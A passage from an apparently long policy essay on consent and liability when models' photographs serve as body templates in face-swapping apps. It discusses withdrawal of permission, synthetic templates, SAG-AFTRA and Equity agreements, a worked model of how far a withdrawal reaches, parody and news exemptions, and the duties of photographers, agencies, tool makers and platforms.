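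Withdrawal can't change publications, software or other technology already derived from the pictures. Sony AI also doesn't track how people use the dataset, so it relies on them to delete old copies. Both accounts of FHIBE date from around its launch, so they can't show how well people will comply over many years. Still, the procedure protects Ana much more than an irrevocable release does, because someone has to pass her decision on.

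#### Synthetic templates

A library could also use AI to generate its templates, so that no particular person's photograph supplies the body. Ana's picture would then not be used as an input, and a complaint about Ben's composite would be less likely. People whose pictures helped train the generator could still object. An app maker should keep a record of how it made each template, in case a real person recognises herself in it, as the Chinese actress did.

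Synthetic templates would also take work away from Ana. They are probably the safest option for Ben and the people in source pictures when it comes to ordinary portraits, but a model who wants to sell her likeness may prefer a paid library that she can leave.

### Collective agreements

Unions have negotiated terms that Ana would struggle to get alone. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract requires producers to get a performer's consent before creating any digital replica or training AI on the performer's data. Producers must normally give 48 hours' notice, according to DLA Piper (2025). ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) adds that they need further written consent to show a replica nude or to change features such as hair colour, unless the first agreement covered this. The minimum pay for each commercial that uses a replica's performance is 1.5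 times the session fee, plus use and holding fees.

SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film and television agreement goes further in limiting when companies may collect the data. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers must have an "articulable business reason" to scan a performer and can't use a replica to replace a performer who is on strike. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) reports that 91.42% of returned ballots favoured the deal.

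The agreement also includes terms meant to stop producers from avoiding these costs by using wholly invented performers. Producers state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". If the two sides can't agree on a use, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human performer would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A similar rule for template libraries could protect models' jobs, though it would make the safest kind of template more expensive.

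British performers have bargained by threatening to refuse scans. In a December 2025 ballot by the union Equity, 99% of those voting said they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure better AI terms, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). IBC puts turnout at 75.1% of 7,732 eligible members. The producers' association Pact then improved its offer, but Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* describes Equity as still seeking an agreement after the American deal. In Wales, Equity already has a television agreement requiring prior informed consent to digitally recreate or reuse performances, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal*.

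Ana would probably get none of these terms. According to the law firm Wigdor, US models typically can't unionise because the law largely presumes they are independent contractors. A union contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and the maker of Ben's app probably hasn't signed one. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) describes a replica to members as a copy of "your voice and/or likeness", which may not cover a composite with Ben's face. Unions could cover such composites by bargaining over the use of a member's body or movement under another identity.

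| Design | What Ana gets | What Ben gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific release | A choice about each kind of template | A template with permission that fits the use | Apps that copy pictures without a licence |
| Notice and removal | A way to stop a composite she finds | A chance to reply, if the rules require one | Composites she never finds |
| Platform permissions | Control of her template while the app exists | Control of his enrolled face | Other tools and downloaded copies |
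| Consented library | Payment and a way to leave | A checked source | False sellers and high set-up costs |
| Synthetic library | No direct use of her picture | Less risk of a complaint | Lost work and doubts about training |
| Collective agreement | Minimum pay and consent terms, if she is covered | Little direct protection | Most models and app makers are outside it |

### How many composites does a withdrawal reach?

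How much Ana gains by withdrawing her permission depends on how often the app checks it. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that her template would be available for 12 months and users would make 1,000 composites a month. She withdraws after three months. The app still stores 40% of the composites made by then and deletes them when it learns of her decision, but users have taken the other 60% elsewhere.

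If *r* is the number of composites a month, *T* the template's planned life, *t* the time of withdrawal, *d* the delay before the app learns of it and *h* the share it can delete, the number of composites that her withdrawal reaches is:

r(T − t − d) + h · r(t + d)

The first part is the number of composites the app never makes, and the second is the number it makes and later deletes. Both are zero if the app checks consent only when it licenses the picture and nobody notifies it of the withdrawal.

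| When the app checks | Never made | Made, then deleted | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at licensing | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Once a month, with the longest delay | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| At every generation | 9,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Checking for withdrawn templates at every generation reaches 85% of the composites, compared with 80% for a monthly check and none for a single check at licensing, so most of the benefit comes from repeating the check at all. A small developer that downloads a list of withdrawn templates every night would do almost as well as one that sends a query for each picture.

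Ana has less protection when a template becomes popular quickly. If users made 9,600 of the 12,000 composites in the first three months, checking at every generation would prevent only 2,400. Deletion would remove another 3,840, leaving 5,760 beyond her control. It would then matter more that the original release had excluded the uses she most objected to.

The licence on the source picture also has to allow withdrawal. Ginsburg and Austin quote the summary of the Creative Commons attribution licence, which says that the licensor can't revoke it while users follow its terms. A photographer who promises Ana that she can withdraw shouldn't release her picture under that licence.

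### Can people get around the rules?

If Ben runs a face-swapping program on his own computer, he can turn off any permission check or choose a program without one, and no registry can prevent that. Lawmakers could still regulate anyone who distributes a ready-made catalogue of templates for the program, and Ana could still ask platforms to remove what Ben publishes. Neither measure would affect what he makes and keeps at home, and enforcing a rule there would mean inspecting people's private files.

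Stripping the record from a picture's metadata matters less inside an app, because the app maker already knows which template it used. It matters more once Ben posts the composite elsewhere. OpenAI kept internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora even without an attached record. A template app could keep a similar index of its outputs and let agencies ask whether the app made a particular picture. The index would need a time limit, since it would also contain Ben's face.

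If an anonymous account posts the composite, the person in the source picture may have nobody to sue. A rule making the app maker legally responsible for the templates it offers would protect that person better than one requiring every uploader to show a passport. The app could log the account and template number for a short period and disclose them only under a court order. This wouldn't help if the app maker were also anonymous, but payment companies and app stores can usually identify the app makers they pay.

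Financial pressure is harder to deal with because every document may be in order. Preminger and Kugler report an allegation that studios proposed scanning extras for one day's wage and then using their likenesses forever. An extra who needs that wage may sign even if she objects. Banning such deals would take income from people who want to make them. A minimum payment, an expiry date and a right to withdraw without returning the money would reduce the harm of signing under pressure. FHIBE's rule against helping people through the forms is worth copying when the helper is paid per signature, but anyone who finds the form difficult should be able to get independent advice.

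### Parody, news, small developers and privacy

An obvious parody of a politician should not require the politician's consent, because powerful people could then veto jokes about themselves. This is a weaker reason to use a source picture without the consent of the person in it. If a satirist puts a minister's face on a stranger's picture, the joke is about the minister, and the satirist could instead use a synthetic template or one whose subject has consented. An exception should apply when the joke is about the source picture itself, as with a new version of a famous photograph.

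The exception shouldn't cover everything someone calls satire. Preminger and Kugler warn that New York's broad protection for satire could let the makers of most deepfakes argue that they were mocking somebody. They propose asking whether a work is transformed enough to offset the risk that people will mistake it for a real record. That test protects the person who seems to appear in the picture. To protect the source person as well, courts would also have to ask whether the joke needed that person's body.

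News organisations should be exempt from having to get Ana's permission, because they need to show composites when they report on them, and a duty to ask first could hide the abuse from the public. They can usually blur a sexual picture, though. A documentary maker who replaces a witness's face to protect her should need her permission and shouldn't use a stranger's face. News value doesn't justify every use of a performance. In a 1977 case that Preminger and Kugler discuss, the US Supreme Court held that a television station could be liable for broadcasting a "human cannonball" performer's entire short act in a news report.

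Small developers will object to the cost, and FHIBE's figures support that objection. At about $30 per usable picture, 500 templates would cost roughly $15,000 to collect, but the cost of lawyers, checks and software wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of pictures. A small developer shouldn't have to build its own registry, and could instead license templates from a shared library or use synthetic ones. If it can't afford to find out whether Ana agreed, it can leave her picture out.

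Strict rules can also exclude people from paid work. FHIBE didn't accept residents of California, Illinois, Washington or Texas. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain this, but legal risk under the Illinois biometric law is a likely reason for excluding at least that state's residents. Legislators could reduce that risk by stating clearly what a valid consent form must contain.

Most of the requirements don't need a registry of everyone's faces or bodies, which would be a serious privacy risk. A simpler registry could store a number for each photograph, the permitted uses and whether Ana has withdrawn, while the agency keeps her name and contract separately. An app would send the number and receive a yes or no. This wouldn't find copies that lack a number, but Ana could choose to add a fingerprint of the photograph to help find them, without submitting measurements of her face.

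### Who should do what?

The photographer and agency can change their forms and contracts now. The app maker can also do most of its part voluntarily, but Ana needs a law that holds the company responsible if it doesn't.

| Party | Duties | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Ask about template, sexual and political uses separately; give Ana a copy; pass on her withdrawal | To stop vague releases from counting as permission |
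| Agency | Check the release; pay Ana a share; keep her permission up to date; notify customers when she withdraws | To make it act for Ana, unless its contracts give her that right |
| Tool maker | License each template for this use; recheck permission; confirm and then delete Ben's selfie; keep a limited log | For liability when Ana isn't recognisable |
| Platform | Preserve records; accept the original photograph as evidence; tell Ben about removals; let him reply | For removal of non-sexual composites |
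| User | Upload only a face he has permission to use; respect the template's limits; remove the composite after a valid complaint | Mostly no, though some publicity laws don't cover private users |

The new liability should cover any template that keeps a substantial part of someone's body or performance without permission, even if nobody recognises the person in the result. A court could order the tool maker to remove the template, hand over its earnings from the template and pay a fixed minimum sum. The minimum matters because Ana may be unable to prove any lost income, and the awards in the Chinese cases were too small to deter the maker of a large app. Setting the minimum per template instead of per composite would keep one honest mistake from ruining a small developer.

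In the United States, legislators could start with sexual and political templates, where the copyright objection to such a right would be weakest. For other templates, a state could begin by requiring specific releases and leave the broader right to Congress, which can change copyright law.

Ben shouldn't have to investigate Ana's contract. If he used his own face, followed the app's limits and had no reason to doubt the template, the app maker should pay any claim over the source picture. He should lose that protection if he uploaded Clara's face without asking her, or kept the composite online after learning that Ana had never agreed to it.
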